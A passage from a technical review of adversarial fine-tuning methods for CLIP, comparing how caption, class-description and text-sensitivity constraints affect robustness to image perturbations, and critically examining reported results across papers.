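| FARE | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Captions only | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Class names and feature distance | 0.404 | 0.099 | 0.155 |
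| QT-AFT (captions and feature distance) | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

QT-AFT's attack targets captions and, as expected, lowers caption similarity most. FARE's attack uses no text, yet it moves images further from their captions than TeCoA's attack on class names does. This supports the view that attacks on a class name leave much of the image's content unchanged. However, QT-AFT's attack moves images less far from the class name than TeCoA's does, and less far from the original image than FARE's does.

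The loss also requires less detail than a 50-word caption provides. With 1,000 classes and 128 images in a batch, the chance that another image in the batch shares a given image's class is only about 12%, so the object's name alone would usually be enough to pick out the right caption.

### Captions and class names on the same images

For the main test, the researchers trained a medium-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and attacked it at the same budget with the two PGD versions from AutoAttack. They also trained a version of QT-AFT with class names instead of captions, which amounts to adding TeCoA's loss to FARE's. The table includes an average without PCAM, a tissue dataset that can inflate robust accuracy.

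| | Clean, 16 unseen datasets | Under attack, 16 unseen datasets | Under attack, without PCAM | Under attack, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Class names and feature distance | 49.7% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 26.9% |
| QT-AFT | 51.6% | 25.8% | 24.6% | 19.6% |

On 12 of the 16 unseen datasets, QT-AFT was the most robust of the methods tested. It beat FARE by 3.4 points on average, and by slightly more with PCAM excluded.

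The comparison of TeCoA and FARE left open whether using class names reduces clean accuracy, and the version with class names helps answer this. Adding the feature-distance term to TeCoA's loss raised clean accuracy on unseen datasets from 43.3% to 49.7%, nearly as high as FARE's. Most of TeCoA's disadvantage therefore came from not limiting how far the features could move, and class names do little harm to clean accuracy when another term sets that limit.

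Training with captions instead of class names, with the same images and feature-distance term, raised robustness by 2.5 points on unseen datasets but lowered it by 7.3 points on ImageNet. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for using richer text, although the two versions also differ in their loss. The class-name version compares each image with all 1,000 classes, while the caption version compares it with the 128 captions in the batch.

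The size of the advantage also depends on tuning. With $\lambda$ set to 1, 5 or 15 instead of 10, QT-AFT averaged between 24.4% and 24.9% under attack, so its lead over class names would be 1.1 to 1.6 points. The researchers compared these settings using the same kind of averages they used to judge the method.

QT-AFT's lead over FARE varied with the attack, from about half a point to 4.6 points in three further tests. With a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, QT-AFT averaged 24.7% under attack and FARE 25.5%. But FARE scored 48.0% on PCAM both with and without an attack, as a model that always gives the same answer would. Excluding PCAM from the average puts QT-AFT ahead, 24.3% to 23.5%, a much smaller lead than on the medium-sized model. QT-AFT also had higher clean accuracy, 57.2% against 54.5%.

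### Which words in the captions help

The researchers then removed some kinds of words from the captions and repeated the training. "Function words" are words such as "on", "and" and "the".

| Text used in training | Under attack, 16 unseen datasets | Without PCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 25.8% | 24.6% |
| Nouns only | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| No function words | 24.9% | 24.0% |
| No adjectives or adverbs | 24.3% | 22.8% |
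| All words, in random order | 24.0% | 23.0% |
| No nouns | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| Class names | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| No text (FARE) | 22.4% | 20.7% |

From these results, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* concludes that adjectives, adverbs, function words and word order all contribute to robustness. The nouns-only run makes this doubtful. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered the score by 1.5 points, but removing everything except the nouns lowered it by only 0.2. Unless the other words do harm when the adjectives are missing, this is probably because scores vary by a point or more from one training run to the next. The table doesn't show the variation over repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

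Captions reduced to their nouns beat class names by 2.3 points, so much of the benefit doesn't require sentences. For the picture of the dog, such a caption would be a list like "dog collar grass pond ducks". The lead could come from naming several things in the picture instead of one, or from using different captions for different pictures in the same class.

Removing the nouns from the captions raised accuracy under attack from 14.6% to 20.8% on DTD, a dataset of textures with classes such as "striped". That makes sense if adjectives teach the encoder about textures. However, the sample may have been small. The stated sample is 1,000 images per dataset, but all twelve DTD scores in this experiment, clean and attacked, correspond to whole numbers of images out of 96. If the sample was 96, the number of correctly classified images rose from 14 to 20.

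Even captions with no nouns beat FARE, by 0.8 points, or 2.2 without PCAM. The remaining words may carry enough meaning to help, or each image may only need its own distinctive target. Swapping captions among images of the same class would help separate these explanations, because the class information and caption style would stay the same but the details would no longer describe the image. None of the runs in the table does this.

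The choice of captioning model mattered less than the choice between captions and class names. Training with captions from a smaller InternVL model, which tends to write shorter captions than InternVL-2.5-8B, gave 24.7% accuracy under attack. Captions from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is also small but comes closer to the full 50 words, gave 25.5%. The captions from the two InternVL models matched their images about equally well as measured by CLIP, so the researchers attribute the difference between those two results to the amount of detail.

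### Several descriptions for each class

QT-AFT needs a caption for every training image. SAFT, the method in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), takes less work because it describes each class once and uses those descriptions for all the class's images. They first checked whether attacks on a fixed phrase also work against other wordings. On six animal classes from ImageNet, attacks that always lowered the image's similarity to "A photo of a" plus the class name lowered its average similarity to richer descriptions in only 64.8% of cases, and some raised it. This suggests that part of an attack is specific to the wording, but the test covered only similarity to the correct class, and an attack can also succeed by making a wrong class more similar.

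SAFT uses a language model to describe what each class looks like. For a platypus, a description might mention a beaver with a duck's bill. To remove mistaken descriptions, SAFT compares each one with the class name using CLIP's text encoder and keeps the five closest. Zhang and colleagues call this "hallucination-aware", but closeness to a name is only a rough test of truth. The filter should remove descriptions that are off topic, but a false description of a dog could still score well if it repeats the word "dog".

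The training attack lowers the average similarity between the image and the $K$ remaining descriptions $t^{(1)},\dots,t^{(K)}$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(\phi(z),\psi(t^{(k)})\big).$$

If every embedding is first scaled to length 1, the average similarity between an image and its class's descriptions equals the dot product of the image's embedding with the average of the text embeddings. For example, if two descriptions are at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) and an image is at (1, 0), the similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.7. The dot product of the image with the average text embedding, (0.7, 0.7), is also 0.7. SAFT therefore still pulls all images of a class towards one target, as TeCoA does. The descriptions change where the target lies, but the encoder doesn't learn from them how one sports car differs from another.

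SAFT uses the same loss as TGA-ZSR, covered in the next section, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of the text. The table shows averages over 15 unseen datasets at a perturbation size of 1/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| | Trained on Tiny-ImageNet, PGD | Trained on Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Trained on ImageNet, PGD | Trained on ImageNet, clean |
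|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 26.0% | 23.6% | 31.3% | 53.6% |
| TGA-ZSR | 31.5% | 28.9% | 29.0% | 62.4% |
| SAFT | 35.4% | 30.1% | 30.8% | 63.1% |

The descriptions appear to add 3.9 points to TGA-ZSR's accuracy under PGD, but only 1.2 under AutoAttack. After training on ImageNet, SAFT was slightly less robust than TeCoA. Its clean accuracy was much higher, but TGA-ZSR already had most of that advantage. SAFT's results look better on a larger CLIP model, with 53.5% accuracy under attack compared with 43.5% for FARE. But on three datasets in that test, SAFT's accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

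Accuracy varied erratically with the number of descriptions. Zhang and colleagues tested one to ten descriptions and measured average accuracy under PGD on four datasets, including the training set. One description gave 50.3%, three gave 43.9%, five gave 53.2% and seven gave 45.2%. TGA-ZSR, which uses no descriptions, averages 47.1% on the same datasets, so half of the ten settings did worse than this baseline. If richer meaning produced the gain, adding a third description should not have lowered accuracy by seven points. Zhang and colleagues chose five after seeing these results, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

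Filtering raised average robust accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4% on the 15 datasets, and the choice of language model changed the four-dataset average by up to about five points. Both results suggest that the text affects training, but neither shows that the effect depends on the text being accurate. Training with descriptions written for other classes would test this better, but the ablations don't include it.

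Broader class names are another source of text. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks and trains each image at several levels of a class tree, so that a picture of a kit fox also has to match "canine" and "carnivore". The method places the embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space with room for many branches near its edge. With the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, it averaged 42.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 across 15 datasets, including ImageNet, the training set. TeCoA averaged 37.6% and AoS, a method from 2025, averaged 42.2%. The class tree may not explain all of the lead over TeCoA, because the method also perturbs text embeddings during training and trains the last layer of the text encoder. Using five different trees instead of one raised accuracy under PGD from 44.3% to 45.4%, which is more direct evidence that varied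 class text helps. Testing a tree that groups classes at random would show whether the groupings have to make sense.

### Web images with their own texts

AdvFLYP changes the training images as well as the text. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarial fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training, so AdvFLYP uses a million randomly chosen image-text pairs from the web collection LAION-400M, slightly fewer pairs than ImageNet has images. In each batch of 256 pairs, the attacker changes all the images together to raise CLIP's contrastive loss, and the image encoder then learns to match the attacked images with their texts. The text encoder stays frozen; training it too lowered accuracy under attack by almost four points.

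Web texts often describe their images poorly, so a fuller version of AdvFLYP adds two loss terms that limit how much the encoder changes. One keeps the embedding of an attacked image close to both the new encoder's embedding of the clean image and the original CLIP's embedding of the attacked image. The other does the same for the probabilities that the model assigns to the texts in the batch. Xing and colleagues added the same kinds of terms to TeCoA, so their effect can be separated from that of the web data. The figures are averages over 14 unseen datasets, with AutoAttack at 1/255.

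| Added terms | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, under attack | AdvFLYP, clean | AdvFLYP, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 32.2% | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| Probabilities | 54.3% | 33.9% | 53.9% | 37.4% |
| Embeddings | 52.3% | 32.9% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Both | 54.2% | 33.9% | 55.8% | 37.7% |

AdvFLYP was more robust than TeCoA in every row, by 2.1 to 3.9 points, so the added terms don't explain its lead. With web data, the term for matching probabilities mainly improved robustness, and the term for matching embeddings mainly improved clean accuracy. FARE had higher clean accuracy than any version of AdvFLYP, at 59.5%, but its accuracy under attack was only 21.0% in these tests.

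TGA-ZSR, a baseline whose loss SAFT also uses, scored 0.1% under AutoAttack in Xing and colleagues' tests and 28.9% in Zhang and colleagues'. The two teams trained it on different datasets, but the gap is so large that SAFT's 1.2-point gain under AutoAttack is hard to rely on without an independent test.

### Separating the texts from the pictures

AdvFLYP differs from TeCoA in its loss, texts and images. To test the loss alone, Xing and colleagues trained on ImageNet with the contrastive loss and class names. Accuracy under attack was 31.2%, slightly below TeCoA's 32.2%, so the contrastive loss doesn't help by itself. This test puts the contrastive loss at a slight disadvantage, because more than a fifth of the images in a batch of 256 would share their class with another image, and the loss treats that image's identical text as a wrong answer. Still, the result makes it less likely that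 QT-AFT's advantage over class names came from its contrastive loss.

Training on ImageNet images captioned by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with the same contrastive loss, was reportedly more robust than existing methods but less robust than AdvFLYP. Together with QT-AFT's comparison on fixed images, this result suggests that captions help even when the images stay the same, and that web data adds a further gain. That gain could come from the web images or from their human-written texts, since AdvFLYP changes both.

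Results on individual datasets suggest that coverage, meaning what the training data includes, is a factor. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack without the added terms.

| | TeCoA | AdvFLYP |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 11.8% | 22.5% |
| Food | 25.3% | 33.0% |
| Pet breeds | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| Satellite images | 13.1% | 4.7% |

AdvFLYP did best on cars, where ImageNet's labels are coarse, but did worse than TeCoA on pets, where ImageNet has detailed dog-breed labels. A random sample of web images and texts is unlikely to include much that resembles the satellite dataset.

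The amount of data matters too. With 100,000 pairs instead of a million, the full version of AdvFLYP's accuracy under attack fell from 37.7% to 31.8%, slightly below TeCoA trained on ImageNet. A small sample of varied web data therefore cannot replace a large labelled dataset. Training FARE on the same million web images, without their texts, would show how much of the gain depends on language.

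## Keeping the original model's image-text relations during adversarial training

FARE preserves an image's similarity to every text by keeping its whole embedding close to the original. Four other methods use text to select what fine-tuning must preserve. PMG-AFT and AGFT preserve the original model's probabilities for the class texts, and TGA-ZSR preserves maps of where an image matches its class name. TRAG, published in October 2026, limits how far the image embedding can move, mainly in the directions to which the text encoder is most sensitive.

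### Preserving predictions

PMG-AFT, from Wang and colleagues, adds two terms to TeCoA's loss. Let $p(z)$ be the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the class texts when it sees the attacked image $z$, and $p(x)$ its probabilities for the clean image. The frozen original model gives the probabilities $p_{\text{org}}(z)$. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p_{\text{org}}(z)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p(x)\big).$$

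KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The original model also receives the attacked image, which is a risk because it has no defence. The two models are identical when training starts, so an attacked image that works against one also works against the other.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the small ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255. They added the terms one at a time and averaged the results over 16 datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet.

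| | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 47.0% | 27.0% |
| With the original model's predictions | 58.3% | 28.4% |
| With both added terms | 55.7% | 32.0% |

Matching the original model mostly restored clean accuracy. Most of the robustness gain, 3.6 of 5.1 points, came with the other term, which trains the fine-tuned model to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images and doesn't involve the original model.

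Wang and colleagues got worse results when they matched features instead of predictions, with at most 24.5% accuracy under attack. They used the original model's features for the attacked image as the target, and the attack may have corrupted those features. FARE instead uses the original embedding of the clean image, so this result is not good evidence against it.

PMG-AFT still specialised in ImageNet's photographs, despite preserving the original model's predictions. Xing and colleagues compared a PMG-AFT model trained on ImageNet with their own AdvFLYP, trained on web images. Under PGD at 1/255, PMG-AFT scored 39.4% on ImageNet and AdvFLYP scored 31.2%. On four datasets that share ImageNet's classes but contain different kinds of picture, PMG-AFT averaged 19.7% and AdvFLYP 20.6%.

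*AGFT* (Cui, Guan and colleagues, 2026) removes the labels from the loss. The target for each attacked image is the original model's probabilities for the clean image. If the original model assigns a cat image much more probability of being a lynx than a truck, the target preserves that difference, while a label would treat both as equally wrong.

AGFT also softens the target by multiplying the original similarities by $\gamma=0.4$. With $c_j$ for the fine-tuned model's similarity to class text $j$, the loss is smallest when

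$$\frac{e^{c_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{c_k/\tau}} = \frac{e^{\gamma c_j^{\text{org}}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma c_k^{\text{org}}/\tau}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c_j = \gamma c_j^{\text{org}} + \text{constant}.$$

AGFT therefore aims to keep the texts in the same order of similarity to an image but shrink the differences between them to 40% of their original size. If a picture has similarities of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog", the gap of 0.05 becomes 0.02. In Cui and colleagues' measurements, the average gap between the best-matching text and the mean over all texts was 0.075 in the original CLIP and 0.029 after AGFT, which is 39% as large and close to the intended 40%.

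They trained on ImageNet at 1/255 and averaged over 15 datasets, including ImageNet:

| | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.9% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 59.2% | 41.7% | 40.1% |
| TGA-ZSR | 55.1% | 40.8% | 39.9% |
| AGFT | 61.4% | 46.6% | 42.8% |

PGD overstated AGFT's robustness more than that of the other methods. AGFT led PMG-AFT by 4.9 points under PGD but by 2.7 under AutoAttack. Most of the gain seems to come from replacing the labels, since AGFT reached 45.1% under PGD without softening and with CLIP's usual temperature. The chosen settings added 1.5 points, but Cui and colleagues compared settings on the same 15-dataset averages they used to judge the method.

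### Preserving attention maps

CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches and computes features for each patch before combining them. In TGA-ZSR, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, multiply each patch's features by the text embedding of the correct class. The products form a map of where the picture matches the text. Yu and colleagues noticed that attacks shift these maps, for example from an animal's head to the background, so they trained the model to keep them in place:

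$$L = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\,\|A(z)-A_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2 + \beta\,\|A(x)-A_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2.$$

$A$ is the fine-tuned model's map and $A_{\text{org}}$ is the original model's. Suppose the original map assigns 0.9 to a cat and 0.1 to the sofa behind it, and the attacked map assigns them 0.3 and 0.7. The distance between the maps is 0.85. With $\alpha$ set to 0.08, this adds 0.07 to the loss.

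After training on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, TGA-ZSR averaged 42.1% robust accuracy on 16 datasets under PGD with 100 steps, compared with 32.5% for PMG-AFT and 18.3% for FARE. The map term for clean images improved robust accuracy far more than the one for attacked images. Adding the attacked-image term to TeCoA's loss raised robust accuracy from 29.5% to 31.7%, and then adding the clean-image term raised it to 42.0%.

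To test the role of text, Yu and colleagues replaced the text-guided maps with Grad-CAM maps, which they call vision-based. Robust accuracy was 29.5% and clean accuracy 45.0%, and they credit the text for the better results with text-guided maps. But both figures are within 0.1 points of those from training with no map terms at all. The vision-based maps apparently had no effect on training, perhaps because Yu and colleagues had chosen $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the text-guided maps. The results depend heavily on those weights. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.08 to 0.09 lowered robust accuracy from 42.0% to 32.3%, and lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.03 lowered it to 31.6%. The comparison can't show that text matters unless the weights are also tuned for the vision-based maps.

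### Why measurements of TGA-ZSR disagree

*Quality Text, Robust Vision*, the QT-AFT paper, tested TGA-ZSR and found that it averaged 10.3% under attack, less than half of FARE's 22.4%. The table lists this result with other measurements. Attacks labelled AutoAttack use either the full AutoAttack set or only its two versions of PGD.

| Tested by | Training data | Attack | TGA-ZSR | PMG-AFT | FARE |
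|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | PGD, 1/255 | 42.1% | 32.5% | 18.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 30.9% | 30.8% | 19.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | 100 ImageNet classes | PGD, 1/255 | 24.7% | 23.9% | 11.4% |
| QT-AFT researchers | ImageNet | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 10.3% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| Cui and colleagues | ImageNet | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 19.8% | 5.2% | – |
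| TRAG researchers | ImageNet | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 18.7% | 17.6% | 17.9% |

The larger perturbation budget accounts for much of the drop. In the TRAG paper's tests, TGA-ZSR scored 37.7% when trained and attacked at 1/255, about 19 points more than at 4/255. But the budget doesn't explain why TGA-ZSR led FARE by 24 points in one study and trailed it by 12 in another.

TGA-ZSR's lead over PMG-AFT also depends on the type of attack. In Yu and colleagues' own tests, it fell from 9.6 points to 0.1 under AutoAttack, and they acknowledge that this improvement is limited. They also set $\beta$ to 0.009 for that test, so they used a different model from the one that scored 42.1%. It is unknown how the 42.1% model would do under AutoAttack.

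Changing the training data had a similar effect. When trained on 100 ImageNet classes, TGA-ZSR led PMG-AFT by 0.8 points on average, all of it from PCAM, the two-class tissue dataset, where TGA-ZSR scored 37.1% and PMG-AFT 17.9%. Without PCAM, PMG-AFT led 24.3% to 23.9%.

The large lead over FARE may also be because Yu and colleagues tested an unusual version of FARE. In their tests, training with FARE raised clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 57.3% to 77.5%. FARE uses no labels, so it has no obvious way to teach the model Tiny-ImageNet's classes. The rise would make sense if their version included a loss that uses labels. In the TRAG researchers' tests at 1/255, FARE was slightly more robust than TGA-ZSR (38.7% against 37.7%).

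The 10.3% also looks unreliable. The TGA-ZSR model behind it had a clean accuracy of 83.4% on ImageNet, at least 20 points above the other fine-tuned models in the comparison. Without an attack, it scored 83.9% on Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, but only 15.1% on the similar Caltech101. It scored 0.2% on satellite images, although random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Something probably went wrong in training or testing.

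The training budget is one possible explanation. Cui and colleagues also trained TGA-ZSR at 1/255 and attacked it with PGD at 4/255, and it scored the same 10.3%. The match may be a coincidence, but a model trained against weaker attacks would also tend to have higher clean accuracy on ImageNet.

Measurements of PMG-AFT vary almost as much. For models trained on Tiny-ImageNet and tested with AutoAttack at 1/255, Wang and colleagues, who developed the method, reported 17.9%, while Yu and colleagues reported 30.8%. A method's score can change by more than the usual gap between methods when another team retrains it, so rankings are informative only within a study, and only if the baseline results are plausible.

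### What matching features and matching predictions leave unprotected

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* compares the two older kinds of constraint by writing both as penalties on drift. Scale every embedding to length 1, and let $r_{\text{org}}(x)$ be the original embedding of a clean image and $r(z)$ the fine-tuned model's embedding of the attacked one. The drift is

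$$\Delta = r(z)-r_{\text{org}}(x).$$

The image's similarity to a text with embedding $s$ then changes by exactly $s\cdot\Delta$, so preserving the image's relation to that text means keeping the drift $\Delta$ small in the direction of $s$.

Feature matching penalises the squared length of the drift, $\|\Delta\|^2$, so every direction counts equally. Prediction matching works through the class scores. The drift changes the score of class $j$ by $\delta_j = s_j\cdot\Delta/\tau$. If $p_j$ is the original probability of the class, the divergence between the original and the new probabilities is

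$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j} - \sum_j p_j\delta_j.$$

For small changes, this is approximately half the variance of the $\delta_j$, with each class weighted by its probability. The variance can be written as a sum over pairs of classes, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j}p_i p_j\big[(s_i-s_j)\cdot\Delta\big]^2.$$

Drift adds to this penalty only if it changes how much better the image matches one candidate text than another. A pair of texts adds little unless the original model assigned substantial probability to both classes.

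Suppose the candidate texts have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a text not used in training has the embedding (0, 0, 1). If the image embedding drifts by (0, 0, 0.1), feature matching gives a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01, but prediction matching gives none because the image's similarity to each candidate is unchanged. Its similarity to the unseen text has changed by 0.1, which is twice the gap between "cat" and "dog" in the earlier example.

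A drift of (0.1, 0, 0) brings the image closer to the first candidate. If both candidates started at 50%, the variance of the similarity changes is 0.0025. If they started at 99% and 1%, it is about 0.0001, so the same drift gets a penalty 25 times smaller. Feature matching gives a penalty of 0.01 in both cases.

Real training uses far more texts than this. ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512 dimensions, and the differences among 1,000 ImageNet class texts probably cover most of them to some extent. The unequal weights are the larger problem, because for a confidently recognised image nearly all of the penalty falls on a few pairs of classes. The formula also only roughly matches the actual methods. PMG-AFT uses the divergence in the opposite direction and feeds the attacked image to the original model, and AGFT softens the original probabilities.

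### TRAG's penalty on sensitive directions

TRAG penalises drift in every direction in which a small change to a text would move its embedding, and most heavily in the directions where the embedding would move furthest. It starts from a set of anchor texts, by default the 1,000 ImageNet class names. The text encoder converts every token of an anchor into a list of numbers. For each anchor $j$, TRAG then computes the Jacobian $J_j$, a matrix of derivatives that describes how far, and in which directions, the anchor's final embedding would move if those numbers changed slightly.

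If changes to the input are equally likely in all directions, the variances of the resulting changes in the embedding are given by

$$K_j = \frac{J_jJ_j^{\top}}{n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens. TRAG then has to divide a fixed total penalty among the directions. For a direction with variance $k$ and penalty weight $q$, the expected worst-case error in the similarities is proportional to $k/q$. Adding this up over all directions and minimising the sum gives weights proportional to $\sqrt{k}$. With variances of 4 and 1 and a total weight of 3, the best split is 2 and 1, for a sum of 4/2 + 1/1 = 3. An even split would give 3.33.

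Each image gets its own mixture of these weights. The original model computes a probability $\pi_j(x)$ for every anchor from the clean image, and TRAG combines the matrices accordingly:

$$M_x \propto \sum_j \pi_j(x)\sqrt{K_j}, \qquad L = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \lambda\,\Delta^{\top}M_x\Delta.$$

The weights in $M_x$ always add up to the number of dimensions, and $\lambda$ is 15. Computing the anchor matrices takes about six minutes and happens only once, before training.

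In the three-dimensional example, suppose the two candidate texts are the anchors, and the embedding of each moves twice as easily towards the third axis as towards the other anchor. For an image equally related to both, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The penalty for the drift of (0, 0, 0.1) is now 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, twice as much as with feature matching, even though the unseen text was not used in training.

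This assumes that sensitive directions are also the ones that matter for new texts. Most small changes to the encoder's input numbers don't correspond to any real word, and the weights are proven optimal only under this assumption. The researchers checked the assumption before any fine-tuning by comparing each penalty with the directions in which the class texts of the test datasets differ. TRAG's penalty was closer to those directions than the penalties for feature matching or prediction matching, and generally closer than a fixed mixture of the two.

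### Seven methods under the same attack

To compare TRAG with six earlier methods, the researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and then attacked each model, using a budget of 2/255 for both. The attacks were AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, with 20 steps each. The left-hand columns average over 16 datasets, and the right-hand columns leave out ImageNet because all the models were trained on it.

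| | Clean, all 16 | Under attack, all 16 | Clean, without ImageNet | Under attack, without ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.6% | 0.4% | 65.8% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 49.2% | 26.3% | 48.8% | 26.5% |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.3% | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 52.6% | 29.3% | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| QT-AFT | 56.1% | 29.9% | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.1% | 32.0% | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| AGFT | 56.4% | 33.6% | 56.1% | 33.7% |
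| TRAG | 59.6% | 35.1% | 58.8% | 34.7% |

TRAG was the most accurate fine-tuned model both with and without an attack. Leaving out ImageNet reduces its lead over AGFT under attack from 1.5 points to 1.0, and its lead over FARE on clean images from 2.5 to 1.7. TRAG uses ImageNet's labels and AGFT doesn't, which helps explain TRAG's lead of almost 9 points on ImageNet under attack. TGA-ZSR was the second most robust of the seven on ImageNet, but it drops a full point behind FARE when ImageNet is left out.

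TRAG had a bigger advantage on two larger image encoders, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and was 2.8 points more robust than AGFT on both. It also stayed ahead when the researchers trained ViT-B/16 on captioned web images instead of ImageNet. When they then attacked captioned photographs from the Flickr30k dataset, TRAG ranked a correct caption first for 58.7% of them and AGFT for 56.8%.

The test was the same for every model, but the training differed because each method kept its own recipe. FARE and QT-AFT made two passes through ImageNet, TRAG made five and the other four made ten. Schlarmann and colleagues showed that TeCoA's older recipe puts it at a disadvantage on ImageNet. The TRAG researchers also ran all the baselines themselves, and they belong to the group that developed AGFT, the runner-up. No independent test of TRAG appears to have been published yet. Given the conflicting results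 for TGA-ZSR and PMG-AFT, TRAG's one-point lead over AGFT needs confirmation from another team.

### How much the text-based weights add

A second experiment in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* shows more about the role of text, because it changed only the constraint in TRAG's training recipe. In the "same for every image" version, all anchors have equal weight. In the "shuffled" version, each anchor gets the sensitivity matrix of a different, randomly chosen anchor, so a picture of a dog might get the matrix for "teapot".

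| Constraint | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 58.7% | 34.4% |
| Prediction matching | 54.8% | 34.9% |
| Both | 58.7% | 34.4% |
| TRAG, same for every image | 58.9% | 34.7% |
| TRAG, shuffled | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| TRAG | 59.6% | 35.1% |

With this recipe, plain feature matching was more robust than all six earlier methods in the main comparison. It reached 34.4%, about 5 points more than FARE, which also matches features. Most of TRAG's advantage over FARE must therefore come from differences such as the training schedule or the added TeCoA class-name loss, not from the sensitivity of the text encoder. The table has no run without a constraint, so it doesn't show how much the recipe achieves by itself.

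Compared with feature matching, TRAG's weights added 0.7 points under attack and 0.9 on clean images. Judging by the version with shuffled matrices, 0.3 and 0.8 of those points come from pairing each matrix with the right anchor. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so differences this small could be chance. The shuffled matrices still come from the text encoder, so testing whether the encoder's sensitivities matter at all would take another control, such as applying the same weights to random directions.

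The choice of anchor texts made little difference either. TRAG still beat the six earlier methods on both measures when the anchor texts were only the ten class names of CIFAR-10, such as "airplane" and "frog".

There is some evidence that TRAG preserves image-text relations as intended. The researchers compared each fine-tuned model with the original CLIP on clean images from 15 datasets outside the training data. Feature distance is the squared distance between embeddings of length 1, and prediction error is the KL divergence over the dataset's class texts. The last column gives the share of the original model's correct answers that remain correct under attack.

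| | Feature distance under attack | Prediction error under attack | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 0.194 | 1.187 | 39.7% |
| Feature matching, TRAG's recipe | 0.209 | 1.127 | 44.6% |
| Prediction matching, TRAG's recipe | 0.346 | 1.073 | 45.5% |
| AGFT | 0.613 | 1.500 | 45.0% |
| TRAG | 0.271 | 0.995 | 46.3% |

TRAG let the embeddings move further than feature matching did, but the predictions changed less. This is expected if the extra movement is in directions that matter little for the class texts. On clean images, FARE's predictions stayed slightly closer to the original model's than TRAG's did, with an error of 0.433 against 0.453, so TRAG's benefit appears mainly under attack.

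AGFT's large prediction error is partly due to how the error is measured. AGFT is designed to shrink the differences between similarities, which makes the probabilities less extreme and raises the divergence even when the order of the classes stays the same. AGFT kept 45.0% of the correct answers, more than feature matching with TRAG's recipe, although its embeddings had moved much further.

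## Training image and text encoders against attacks on both

The adversarial training described so far changes only the images. That may be enough for zero-shot classification, where the person using the model writes the class texts. But in an image search, someone else may write the text, such as a seller who writes catalogue descriptions.

Changing one character in a search query can make CLIP retrieve the wrong photograph. If "a grizzly bear in the grass" becomes "a !rizzly bear in the grass", a person would still pick out the same photographs, but CLIP's text encoder splits the altered word into different tokens, so the query's embedding may move closer to other pictures. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 1,000 queries for captioned photographs. A large CLIP model ranked the right photograph first for 49.1% of the intact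 queries, and for 37.3% after an attacker changed one well-chosen character in each. Hardening the image encoder can't repair this, because it doesn't change how the text encoder processes the query.

### Clean text for attacked images, clean images for attacked text

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces MMCoA, which trains both of CLIP's encoders and uses each modality to correct the other. It attacks the images with PGD and the texts, such as "This is a photo of a cat", with BERT-Attack. In BERT-Attack, a language model proposes replacements for a word, and the attacker keeps the one that moves the text's embedding furthest. The attacker can replace only one token, usually part of the class name.

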